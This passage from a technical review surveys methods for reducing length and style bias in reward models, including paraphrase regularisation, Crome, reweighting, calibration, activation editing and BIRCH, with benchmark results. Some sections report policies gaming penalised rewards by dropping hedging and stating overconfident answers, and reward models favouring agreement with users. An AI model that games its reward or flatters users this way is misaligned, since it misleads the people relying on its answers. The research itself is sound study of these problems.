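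For one reward model, GRM-Llama3.1-8B, the limit on lost accuracy seems to have reduced the gain in hard accuracy. A single edit with λ fixed at 1 raised hard accuracy by 22.8 points, while the edit that BiasReducer chose raised it by 9.2. The selection rule favours larger changes, so the stronger edit presumably lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs by more than two points.

The effect on policies is better evidence that the correction is useful. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the original version of one reward model and, separately, with the edited version. Its responses averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training with the original reward model and 285 after training with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality at 4.29 out of 10 with the original reward model and 4.53 with the edited one. A second policy, Llama-3.2-3B, also wrote shorter responses with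 the edited reward model (291 words, compared with 318 for the original), at almost the same quality.

### Training for equal scores

A developer can also train a reward model to ignore style without deciding which features to penalise. Wu and colleagues had Llama-3-70B paraphrase every response in a data set of human ratings, then trained the model to score each response and its paraphrase alike. If s is the human rating of response y, and y′ is its paraphrase, the loss is the average of

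( r(x, y) − s )² + α ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )².

The first term is the usual squared error. The second, called a regulariser, penalises any difference between the two scores. Wu and colleagues set α to 10, so a gap of 0.5 between the scores of a response and its paraphrase adds as much to the loss as an error of about 1.6 in predicting the rating.

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a standard model and the regularised one on RewardBench's four categories, before and after reWordBench's transformations.

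| Category | Standard, original pairs | Standard, transformed pairs | Regularised, original pairs | Regularised, transformed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

With regularisation, the transformations lower chat accuracy by 7.9 points instead of 15.3. Of this 7.4-point reduction, 4.3 points come from higher accuracy on transformed pairs and 3.1 from lower accuracy on the originals. In safety, the regularised model is less accurate on both versions, and the drop is smaller only because accuracy fell more on the originals. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the ratings data contain no examples aimed at safety.

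We should expect some loss of ordinary accuracy, because a model could satisfy the second term perfectly by giving every response the same score. A large α therefore discourages the model from separating good answers from bad ones. Wu and colleagues also tried a milder version that treats each paraphrase as an extra example with the same rating. In chat, this lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.6 points, but transformations still reduced the model's accuracy by 12.2 points.

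They then used the regularised and standard models to select responses from a policy and train on them. Using the regularised model led to responses that won up to 59% of comparisons judged by Llama-3-70B. Llama-3-70B had also written the paraphrases, so it may have shared some of the regularised model's preferences.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine training for equal scores with training on real differences in quality. Their method, Crome, prompts a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to list the attributes that make an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy or relevance. The same model then worsens one attribute of a good answer or improves one attribute of a poor answer. The edit is meant to leave everything else unchanged. The original and edited answers form a "causal" pair in which one is clearly better.

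Crome's "neutral" pairs are labeled as ties. To make them, Srivastava and colleagues attach two answers to an unrelated question. Two answers about tax law, for example, are equally useless for a question about baking bread, so any gap in their scores must come from something other than relevance. This method doesn't require rewriting anything or listing the features that the model should ignore.

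Before training, they keep only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure. The causal pairs use the Bradley–Terry loss. If Δ is the gap between the two scores, each neutral pair adds

tie loss = −½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ].

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. It rises to 0.81 for a gap of 1 and to 1.55 for a gap of 3, whichever answer scores higher.

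Srivastava and colleagues trained scalar reward models from Gemma-2-9B with the three methods. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 79.1% with ordinary training, 83.5% with RRM and 85.5% with Crome. Most of Crome's gain came from safety, where accuracy rose from 69.3% to 84.1%. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly, from 97.3% to 96.3%. On Chat Hard, Crome scored 65.8%, better than ordinary training but worse than RRM's 69.2%.

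Using unrelated questions may not teach a model to ignore style, because the model could learn to give the same score to every answer that doesn't fit its question and still reward bold type in answers that do. Srivastava and colleagues tested another kind of neutral pair that avoids this problem. They kept the original question, rewrote the worse answer so that its content matched the better one, and labelled the pair a tie. This version did best on their reconstruction of reWordBench, while the version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. However, a rewritten answer may not match the better one's content exactly.

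Srivastava and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for relying on causal pairs. In a simplified model where every attribute is either present or absent, the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. The argument assumes that changing a real cause of quality doesn't change any feature of style. Length breaks this assumption because a more complete answer is usually longer.

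### Giving some pairs more weight

Developers can change how much each existing pair counts instead of adding new pairs. *Patterning in Practice* uses RM-Bench to find pair weights that reduce the gap between easy and hard comparisons. The method starts with a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on 74,508 preference pairs. It then generates many slightly altered versions of the model's parameters that still fit the training data well.

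Some of these versions do better than others on a given training pair. If the same versions also tend to do better on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, giving the pair more weight should improve hard accuracy. The paper calls this relationship a susceptibility and calculates it for each training pair j as a covariance across the altered versions:

susceptibility of a benchmark loss to pair j = −Cov( benchmark loss, loss on pair j − average training loss ).

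A negative value means that more weight on the pair should lower the benchmark loss. The researchers calculate three susceptibilities per pair, for the easy, normal and hard comparisons. They then set a target of higher loss on easy comparisons and lower loss on hard ones, and solve for the weights:

weight of pair j = 1 + α × (how well pair j's susceptibilities match the target).

Finally, the researchers retrain the model with these weights. About 5% of the weights are negative, and for those pairs they swap the chosen and rejected labels. The table shows percent accuracy before and after, averaged over five training runs.

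| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Maths | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Safety, harmless questions | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |
| All domains | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |

Some of the easy accuracy came from style, so a fall in it does not necessarily mean the model got worse. Normal accuracy, which better measures how well the model recognises errors, fell by 1.5 points. The new weights therefore reduced the style bias without making the model better at judging substance.

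The method worked best in chat, where easy and hard accuracy ended up almost equal, but both are still about nine points below normal accuracy. If the model ignored style, all three would be about the same, so style probably still shifts individual scores, though no longer in a consistent direction. In code, the new weights made almost no difference.

Correcting for length can have side effects, such as the damage on harmless safety questions. The wrong response to these questions is a refusal, which is usually shorter than the right response. The researchers found 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal had lost to an answer at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. Resetting their weights to 1 removed about two-thirds of the damage without reducing the gain in hard accuracy. A more detailed target, which treats each domain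 separately, largely removed the damage without this reset, but hard accuracy rose by 10.2 points instead of 14.2, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4.

Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 graphics processors, but developers can partly reuse the results for other models. The weights from the 9-billion-parameter model raised hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and by 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one. The gain in Llama 3.1 8B was only 2.8 points. All these gains are probably larger than they would be on an independent test, because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the test. The researchers also consulted RewardBench 2 when they chose their settings.

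Li and colleagues also reweight existing pairs, but they need no benchmark of style. They train the text-only model, their detector of shortcuts, alongside the full multimodal reward model. When the text-only model ranks a pair wrongly, the full model probably needs the image, so the algorithm gives that pair more weight:

loss = average of v × [ −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) ],

where v is larger for pairs on which the text-only model fails. The weights change during training as the text-only model learns.

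This retraining raised average accuracy on new data from 68.1% to 78.5%. The main extra work is training the second model. Li and colleagues prefer it to cleaning the data by hand because people may not be able to see every shortcut.

The text-only model can also fail because a label is wrong, and the algorithm would then give more weight to a mistake. The algorithm may also give too little weight to pairs where the text alone is a good reason to prefer one answer, such as when the other contradicts itself. The large gain on new data suggests that these problems were minor for the three data sets tested, but they could matter more with noisier labels.

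### Changing one fact in a caption

If the two responses in a pair have the same style, style can't explain why one is better. Li, Fan and colleagues build such pairs from about 70,000 captions written for images on the web. For example, a program edits a caption about two brown horses so that it describes a red fence as blue. The original caption is the chosen response and the altered one is rejected. Other rejected captions come from rearranging or mixing the originals.

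Only the scoring layer that they add to Qwen3-VL changes during training. It reads the model's internal representation of the caption, averaged over its words, partway through the network. In the smallest version, it has only 2,048 trainable numbers. Training takes eight pairs at a time and compares every original caption with every altered one:

loss = average over i and j of −log σ( 0.1 × ( r(original i) − r(altered j) ) ).

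Only eight of the 64 comparisons in each batch are between a caption and its own altered version. The other 56 involve captions of different images, which may differ in length. But the original and altered captions have similar lengths overall, so length is of little help in telling them apart.

No person labels the training pairs, but Li, Fan and colleagues used a labelled benchmark to choose which layer of the network to read. Their largest model was 6.6 points more accurate than GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on VL-RewardBench and roughly matched it on two other benchmarks. When they trained the scoring layer on the same number of pairs from RLAIF-V, an existing preference dataset with AI-generated labels, it scored three to five points lower.

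They also tried a more obvious source of pairs, in which a person wrote the chosen caption and a vision-language model wrote the rejected one for the same image. The resulting reward model was only 36% accurate on Multimodal RewardBench, where guessing would give about 50%. When it chose among several machine-written captions, it consistently picked the ones with more invented details.

Human and machine captions differ in length and phrasing as well as in accuracy, and a model can lower its loss by learning any of these differences. Accuracy of 36% is too far below 50% for the model to have learned nothing, so it must have learned a pattern that tends to favor the wrong answer on this benchmark. It likely learned to reward text that looks unlike typical machine writing. When all the candidates come from machines, the least typical one may be the one with the most mistakes.

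Even training on the edited captions doesn't guarantee a model that ignores style, since the small and large models had opposite length preferences. Matching the lengths exactly might not have prevented this. If both captions in a pair are always the same length, training doesn't penalize a preference for length, which could come from the underlying language model or from chance.

### What the developer must know in advance

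The methods differ in how much a developer has to know about the fault before correcting it.

| Method | What the developer must specify | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual augmentation | The features to penalise | A language model to add each feature to rejected responses |
| ODIN | Length | Word counts |
| BiasReducer | A list of possible features | Measurements and rewrites for the features, and sample responses from the new data set |
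| Crome | Nothing about style, but a language model must identify the causes of quality | A language model to change one cause at a time |
| Edited captions | Which words state checkable facts about an image | Accurate captions |
| Susceptibility reweighting | A benchmark on which the bias raises or lowers the loss | A large amount of computing and full retraining |
| Paraphrase regularisation | No particular feature | Paraphrases that keep the meaning |
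| Shortcut-aware training | No particular feature | A text-only reward model |

Naming a feature gives the developer the most control, but a list can omit a bias that nobody has noticed. Crome avoids the list by describing quality instead, but it relies on the language model that writes the pairs. If that model rates a confident tone as accuracy, Crome will train the reward model to do the same. The method doesn't seem to depend on one particular language model, however, since Crome still beat ordinary training by 4.5 points on RewardBench with Gemma-3-27B in place of Gemini.

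The last two methods don't need a named feature or a definition of quality, but they still assume something about what should matter. Paraphrase regularisation assumes that two phrasings with the same meaning deserve the same score, even if one is clearer. Shortcut-aware training assumes that a preference is less trustworthy if it can be predicted from the text alone. This second assumption is reasonable for questions about what an image shows, but less so for creative writing about an image, where wording is a large part of the quality.

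### Do the gains carry over to other biases?

Paraphrase regularisation has the clearest evidence of carrying over to changes outside its training data. On Chat Hard, transformations other than paraphrasing lowered the standard model's accuracy by 17.1 points and the regularised model's by 8.9. On reasoning, the drops were 21.9 and 16.6 points. Oddly, the drop from paraphrasing itself hardly changed, going from 6.6 to 6.4 points on Chat Hard and from 4.9 to 5.5 on reasoning. The regulariser may therefore have made scores less sensitive to many kinds of change, instead of teaching the model to recognise equivalent phrasings.

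In its strongest setting, Crome also improved accuracy on 21 of 23 transformations it had not trained on. Part of this gain reflects a better model overall. In the Gemma-3-27B experiment, the transformations lowered accuracy by 25.6% of its original value with ordinary training, 21.6% with RRM and 20.3% with Crome, calculated from the average scores. Most of Crome's advantage over RRM therefore existed before the transformations.

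These transformations change both responses in a pair, so they reveal little about whether a reward model consistently prefers long or formatted answers. *Patterning in Practice* notes that Srivastava and colleagues did not test Crome on RM-Bench, which measures that preference directly.

BiasReducer's results suggest that correcting one named feature has a limited effect on others. For each reward model, Liu, Miao and colleagues chose the single edit that worked best on its ordinary validation pairs and applied it to all three of their benchmarks. This raised average accuracy by 6.6 points on RM-Bench's hard pairs and 10.1 points on the Arena pairs, which both concern length and formatting. On JudgeBiasBench, which covers seven surface features, it raised accuracy by only 1.0 point. Choosing a different edit for each part of JudgeBiasBench raised accuracy by 6.0 points.

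Susceptibility reweighting targeted both length and Markdown, but its weights responded mainly to length. Pairs in which the chosen response had more numbered points tended to get slightly less weight, but this correlation almost disappeared among pairs of similar length. The weights did capture more than word counts, because a simpler reweighting based only on length overcorrected, leaving hard accuracy above easy accuracy, and hurt performance on RewardBench 2 more.

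For multimodal models, shortcut-aware training improved accuracy on data that other teams collected, and edited captions improved it on benchmarks with very different kinds of response. But these data sets don't separate substance from style, so the gains don't show whether either method reduces a preference for padding.

A developer could target style bias more directly by adding tie pairs to the edited captions. These are pairs labelled as equally good that differ only in wording, such as "a red fence" and "a fence that is red in colour". A program could generate many of them without looking at the image. *Patterning in Practice* describes a supporting proof by Moya and colleagues (2026). In a simplified mathematical model, training on ties between responses that differ only in irrelevant features makes the learner less vulnerable to those features, without weakening what it learns about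 the features that matter.

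## Can a finished reward model be corrected?

Developers can make a finished reward model less biased without new training data by adjusting its scores or editing its internal representation of a response. These corrections take little compute and can greatly reduce length bias, but they sometimes overcorrect. They work poorly on biases that are hard to separate from good judgement, such as favouring responses that agree with the user. A model prompted to judge two answers about an image does better if it first corrects both against the image.

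### Subtracting the typical score for each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, leave the reward model alone and correct only its scores. They assume that each score is a sum of two parts:

r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + bias(length of y).

To estimate the bias, they take a large batch of scored responses and work out the typical score at each length, written r̂. Then they subtract it:

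corrected score = r(x, y) − r̂(length of y).

The simplest way to estimate r̂ is to average the scores of responses of similar length. Huang and colleagues mainly use locally weighted regression, which fits a separate straight line around each length and gives more weight to responses close to that length. It then reduces the weight of responses with unusual scores and fits the lines again. The method needs no human labels and corrects 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor.

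Consider three imaginary responses to one prompt:

| Response | Length (words) | Score | Typical score at that length | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 300 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 500 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

Response C has the highest original score, but long responses usually score well, and C is only 0.4 above the typical score for its length. Response A is a full point above the typical score for its own length. The correction reverses the order, so best-of-N selection would return A instead of C.

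The method assumes that quality is unrelated to length, so any trend in the typical scores as length changes must be bias. Huang and colleagues tested it on RewardBench with 33 reward models available in August 2024. Calibration alone raised the average score by 2.93 points. Applying a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character before calibration raised it by 3.11 points.

Part of this gain comes from the benchmark, which favours shorter responses. A program that always picked the shorter response would score 60% on RewardBench and 90% on its Chat Hard category, so a correction that overshoots and penalises length can still raise accuracy. Huang and colleagues tested this by multiplying r̂ by a constant γ before subtracting it. Scores had almost no correlation with length at γ = 1, but the largest average gain came at γ = 1.4. The reward models that most favoured long responses tended to gain the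 most, so the method also corrected some real bias.

Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores to choose preference pairs for training two policies with two reward models. In all four combinations, the policies wrote responses 15% to 24% shorter than when trained using the original scores. Their win rates on AlpacaEval, adjusted statistically for length, rose by about 7 to 10 points.

### Why a curve for all prompts can mislead

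Best-of-N selection compares responses to one prompt, but the typical scores come from responses to many prompts. If essay requests get long answers that score about 5, and questions about capital cities get short answers that score about 2, the typical score rises with length even if length makes no difference among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting it would wrongly penalise the longer essays.

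Fein and colleagues found signs of this problem when they applied the calibration to their five reward models, using 512 AlpacaEval prompts with 64 responses each. The average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts together, but rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, among responses to the same prompt. The correlation was negative for all four newer models after calibration, meaning they now favoured shorter responses.

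On the maths problems in GSM8K, calibration made the same four models favour longer solutions. This may be because hard problems probably lead to long solutions with low scores. The method would then correct for a penalty on length when the low scores were due to difficulty. When the models were used to choose the best of 64 solutions, calibration lowered average accuracy from 62.1% to 61.2%. Most of the drop came from AllenAI-Llama-8B, whose accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

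### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues developed their own correction, which changes the reward model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a response. To correct length bias, they proceed as follows:

1. Record the final activations for pairs of correct maths solutions, one concise and one padded.
2. Subtract the average for the concise solutions from the average for the padded ones, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that tracks padding.
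3. For each new response with activations h, remove the part that lies along p:

   new h = h − (p · h) × p.

4. Pass the new activations to the scoring layer as usual.

If the scoring layer computes a weighted sum, this gives the same scores as BiasReducer's edit along the same direction with λ = 1. The two methods differ in how they find the direction and how much of it they remove.

The table shows how often each reward model preferred a padded correct solution to a wrong one of ordinary length. The gap is this accuracy minus the accuracy for concise correct solutions.

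| Reward model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2 | 75.5 | −25.0 | −6.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0 | 81.4 | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5 | 75.9 | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7 | 69.8 | −7.5 | −5.5 |
| DeBERTa | 83.7 | 46.6 | +34.2 | +0.8 |

The correction worked well for AllenAI-Llama-8B and the two Qwen models, and their accuracy on concise solutions barely changed. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the improvement was too small to rule out chance. DeBERTa lost its length bias but then did slightly worse than guessing, because it had relied on length.

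The same method reduced the average penalty for hedging a correct answer from 22.6 points to almost zero. The models still tended to favour direct answers on questions they could answer correctly, and they favoured hedged answers on most of the questions they couldn't.

Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't significantly degrade accuracy, but their test allowed a loss of up to five points. AllenAI-Llama-8B, which benefited most on padded maths solutions, lost 1.9 points on RewardBench 2.

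A direction found in maths solutions may not suit other kinds of text. Removing it reduced DeBERTa's correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07, but increased AllenAI-Llama-8B's from 0.37 to 0.44. AllenAI-Llama-8B had penalised padding in maths, so the correction raised the scores of long responses, which already tended to score higher on RewardBench 2.

For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues therefore found a new direction by comparing the longest and shortest responses to each of 293 other prompts. When the reward models chose the best of 64 responses, the average correlation within each prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. For four of the five models, the corrected model's choice beat the original model's choice in 51% to 54% of length-adjusted comparisons. On GSM8K, the average accuracy of the chosen solutions rose by 0.7 percentage points, almost entirely because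 DeBERTa improved from 32.8% to 36.4%.

### Biases that resist removal

Fein and colleagues could not remove excessive agreement with the user without losing useful agreement. On BIG-bench, a broad collection of tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted the user's wrong suggestion in 36.5% of the cases where it would otherwise have answered correctly. Removing a direction for agreement lowered this to 16.0%, but it also lowered the rate at which the model accepted correct suggestions on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

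The results for AllenAI-Llama-8B on multiple-choice maths were worse. It accepted 88.7% of wrong suggestions, up from 75.6%, and 27.6% of helpful ones, down from 96.3%.

A likely reason is that the activations represent good and bad agreement in much the same way. Fein and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations to tell the two apart. It scored between 0.49 and 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For length, the scores were 0.84 to 1.00.

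They also class a preference for the writing style of particular language models as resistant, but the classifier results support this less strongly. The first classifier scored 0.66 to 0.85 on style. After they removed the direction it had found, a second classifier scored only 0.53 to 0.62, no better than for length after the same treatment. A single direction may therefore capture much of what a simple classifier can detect about style, although removing it could still damage useful judgements.

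### Fixing the neurons that track style

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* introduces CIRM, which edits individual neurons throughout the network. The method targets five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type and the share of words repeated from the prompt.

CIRM runs the reward model on 500 examples from RewardBench and records each neuron's activation after the last word. For each feature, it selects the neurons whose activations correlate with it most strongly, whether positively or negatively. When the model scores a new response, CIRM sets these neurons to their median activations from the 500 examples, to estimate how the scores would compare if the responses had the same style.

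CIRM changes only 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and 0.085% in FsfairX, a larger one. The neurons that correlate most strongly with style features are mostly in the early layers, which suggests that the models detect style before they have processed much of the meaning. The share of repeated words is an exception in FsfairX.

The researchers compared CIRM with the length calibration on RM-Bench. The table shows accuracy in percent.

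| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, original | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| GRM, length calibration | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| GRM, CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 |
| FsfairX, original | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX, length calibration | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 |

CIRM has little effect on easy pairs, mainly because it leaves most of the bias in place. The CIRM paper presents this small effect as an advantage over calibration, which lowers easy accuracy and raises hard accuracy. But after calibration, GRM's three accuracies are almost equal, as expected of a model that ignores style. Calibration overcorrected only FsfairX, which now favours plain answers by about 20 points.

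Policies trained with CIRM's scores had higher AlpacaEval win rates in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. It isn't clear that less bias was the reason. With FsfairX, the chosen responses in the training pairs favoured four of the five features slightly more often after the correction, yet the policies still improved.

### What else the correction removes

Calibration, direction removal and CIRM all treat whatever varies with a feature as bias, so they also remove any real quality that varies with it. In the example with three responses, suppose that half of the rise in typical scores reflects bias and half reflects more complete answers. The right correction would subtract only half of each typical score, leaving 1.5 for A, 1.5 for B and 1.7 for C. C would then be the best response, but full calibration would rank it last. A developer can use the constant γ to subtract half,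 but can't tell from the scores alone which value is right.

A near-zero correlation between reward and length therefore does not guarantee better choices. On AlpacaEval, removing the length direction moved AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation within each prompt from −0.06 to −0.01, but its new choices won only 46.2% of comparisons with its original ones.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. They trained four policies at each of three penalty strengths, including zero. Under the strongest penalty, responses averaged 170 tokens instead of 204. Stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

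Lamparth and colleagues explain that expressing doubt takes extra words and reward models tend to favour confidence, so the penalised policy could score well by expressing less doubt. The policies trained without a penalty kept their original confidence and accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. It is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, because shorter answers also leave less room to work out a fact before stating it. A fixed penalty is also cruder than calibration, so calibration may not do the same amount of damage.

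A benchmark of existing responses can miss such effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that overshoots or shifts the bias elsewhere, even if the true quality of every response is known. In their proof, the reward model, correction and test set are fixed, and only the policy's starting point varies. Training can then turn out well or badly with the same benchmark scores. They recommend testing a correction by using the corrected model for best-of-N selection or a short training run with at least two different policies, and checking confidence and flattery as well as length.

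### Correcting the answers before judging them

Zou and colleagues take a different approach for judges of answers about images. Their method, BIRCH, doesn't subtract anything from the judge's scores. It gives the judge a text against which it can check the details in both answers:

1. The judge compares each answer with the image, corrects mistakes and removes unsupported claims, with an explanation.
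2. It merges the corrected answers into one text, called an anchor.
3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

In one example, an answer identifies an aircraft as a Boeing 747, but the image doesn't show enough to tell. The judge replaces "Boeing 747" with "a commercial airliner" and adds a note that the exact model can't be confirmed. True details from either answer stay in the anchor, so the judge can still give credit for them.

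On MLLM-as-a-Judge, BIRCH raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8%, though Zou and colleagues' corrections to the human labels may favour a method that checks facts. Stronger models gained more, since the anchor depends on how well the judge reads the picture. Llama 3.2 Vision 90B improved by 9.8 points and the older LLaVA-1.5-13B by 3.3.

BIRCH reduced GPT-4o's informativeness bias only from 59.0 to 44.8 points. This bias is the gap between the model's accuracy on pairs where people chose the more detailed answer and its accuracy on pairs where they chose the less detailed one. Accuracy rose from 85.3% to 90.1% where people chose the more detailed answer, and from 26.3% to 45.3% where they chose the less detailed one. These figures imply that GPT-4o still chose the more detailed answer in about 79% of pairs, down from 82%, while people chose it in 68%. BIRCH therefore made GPT-4o much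 better at judging when to choose the more detailed answer, but only slightly reduced how often it did so.

Zou and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which the judge answers the question itself and uses its own answer as a reference. GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell to 65.1%. The reference helped it reject false details, raising accuracy in the second group to 31.8%, but accuracy in the first group fell to 80.7%. Because the judge wrote the reference without seeing the candidates, the reference left out many of their correct details. In one case the judge rejected a correct description of a sign's position because the reference didn't mention it. The method helped some judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, but BIRCH did better with all eight judges tested.

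A caption of the image had the opposite weakness. In the example of the park whose name isn't visible, the caption didn't mention whether the name could be seen, and the judge accepted the invented name.

BIRCH roughly doubles the time per comparison, from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds in a test with LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, because the judge has to write the anchor first. That is acceptable for a benchmark but slow for training a policy, which can require a very large number of judgements.

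The extra step can also fail. In one example, the judge copied the wrong answer's "5.2 million" into the anchor, when the correct figure was 5,200 million. In another, about the gas inside a balloon, the anchor was accurate, but the judge still preferred a more detailed answer that left out what the balloon contained.

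## When is a preference for length or style legitimate?

A preference for a style is legitimate when the style makes an answer more useful to the person who asked. A longer answer may cover more, a list can make steps easier to follow, and some users ask for one or the other. The preference is an error when it conflicts with the user's request or outweighs a mistake in the answer. Many experiments on style bias don't separate these cases, so some of what they count as bias may be legitimate.

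### The case for rewarding style

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that people can legitimately prefer an answer for its length, and that how much length matters depends on the question. A request for an explanation often calls for detail, while a question about what makes garlic spicy calls for a direct answer. If they are right, a reward model that always ignores length will predict human choices less accurately and serve users worse.

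They tested this on WebGPT, where a reward model with ordinary training was 62.2% accurate. Accuracy fell to 59.1% when they balanced the lengths in the training data and to 57.9% with ODIN, which discards its length score. Their own method keeps the length score and lets the prompt decide how much it counts:

score = quality(x, y) + weight(x) × length score(x, y).

This model was 63.2% accurate, although its scores had almost no overall correlation with length. A policy trained with it wrote shorter answers than one trained with the ordinary reward model. With GPT-4o as the judge, it won 37% of comparisons between the two and lost 28%.

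The one-point gain in accuracy is small, but the losses from the uniform corrections are harder to dismiss. Bu and colleagues also report that ODIN raised the failure rate on "length-sensitive" pairs from 19% to 45%. That is weaker evidence, because they sorted the pairs by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. If the longer answer won in most of the length-sensitive pairs, any correction for length will do worse on them.

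People also differ in what they want, so no single weight for length can be correct. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,396 people's ratings of 29,347 responses. The ratings were associated at least as strongly with length and formatting as with text measures of the qualities people had called important, such as factuality. People who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation.

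None of this justifies rewarding length itself. If long answers are better because they are more complete, a reward model should reward completeness, since a policy can make answers longer without making them more complete.

Individual tastes are also hard to use. Chen, Zheng and Zhu had a median of only six conversations per person, and personal information improved their predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of everyone's pooled preferences.

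### Information and desirability

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, offer a way to separate good reasons for preferring long answers from bad ones. They treat the quality of a response as the sum of two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability is the probability that an annotator will accept the response. It depends on qualities such as correctness and consistency, not on length. Information mass is how much the response says. Hu and colleagues estimate it with conditional entropy, which measures how much information the response contains beyond what the prompt determines.

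In their experiments, GPT-4 wrote ordinary and altered answers to the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval, then judged them. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the result won fewer than half of its comparisons with the ordinary answer. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost, so length alone was not enough to make GPT-4 prefer an answer.

Answers with more or less information gave a different result. The table shows how often each kind of answer won, in percent. The "similar length" column uses reference answers from the same 200-word band, and the last column shows the results after a standard statistical adjustment for length.

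| Kind of answer | People, against ordinary answers | GPT-4, against ordinary answers | People, against answers of similar length | GPT-4, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 29.6 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 56.0 | 54.1 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 58.9 | 49.4 |

People chose the concise answers only 10.8% of the time, which strongly supports the view that longer answers often contain something of value. Hu and colleagues criticise the statistical adjustment because it gives 35.2%, far from the human figure. But the adjustment estimates what would happen at equal length, so it is fairer to compare it with votes on answers of similar length. The difference is then under six points for concise answers and two for detailed ones, but more than nine for the third kind.

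Hu and colleagues also used ten reward models to score the concise, ordinary and detailed answers. All ten gave the concise answers the lowest average score and the detailed ones the highest, which the researchers call length bias. But people ranked the three kinds in the same order, so the order alone isn't evidence of bias.

The size of the gaps is more informative. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the human votes correspond to a gap of about 2.1 between concise and ordinary answers and 0.5 between ordinary and detailed ones. The reward models' average gaps were 2.1 and 0.9. The comparison is rough because the ten models use different scales, but it suggests that the models may overvalue detail once an answer has enough.

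The decomposition implies that a preference for length is a bias only if it remains when information and desirability are held fixed. Padding an answer with repetition leaves its information nearly unchanged. Summarising an answer removes information as well as length, so a lower score for the summary may be deserved.

Information mass is still a poor measure of usefulness, because an invented detail can add as much to it as a true one. Users may also not need more information. Hu and colleagues describe a prompt that asks whether a tweet is offensive, for which GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 500 words and people chose a much shorter one.

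### A feature can be spurious on one list and relevant on another

Lamparth and colleagues formally define a feature as spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other listed features are known. Otherwise, they call it structurally relevant.

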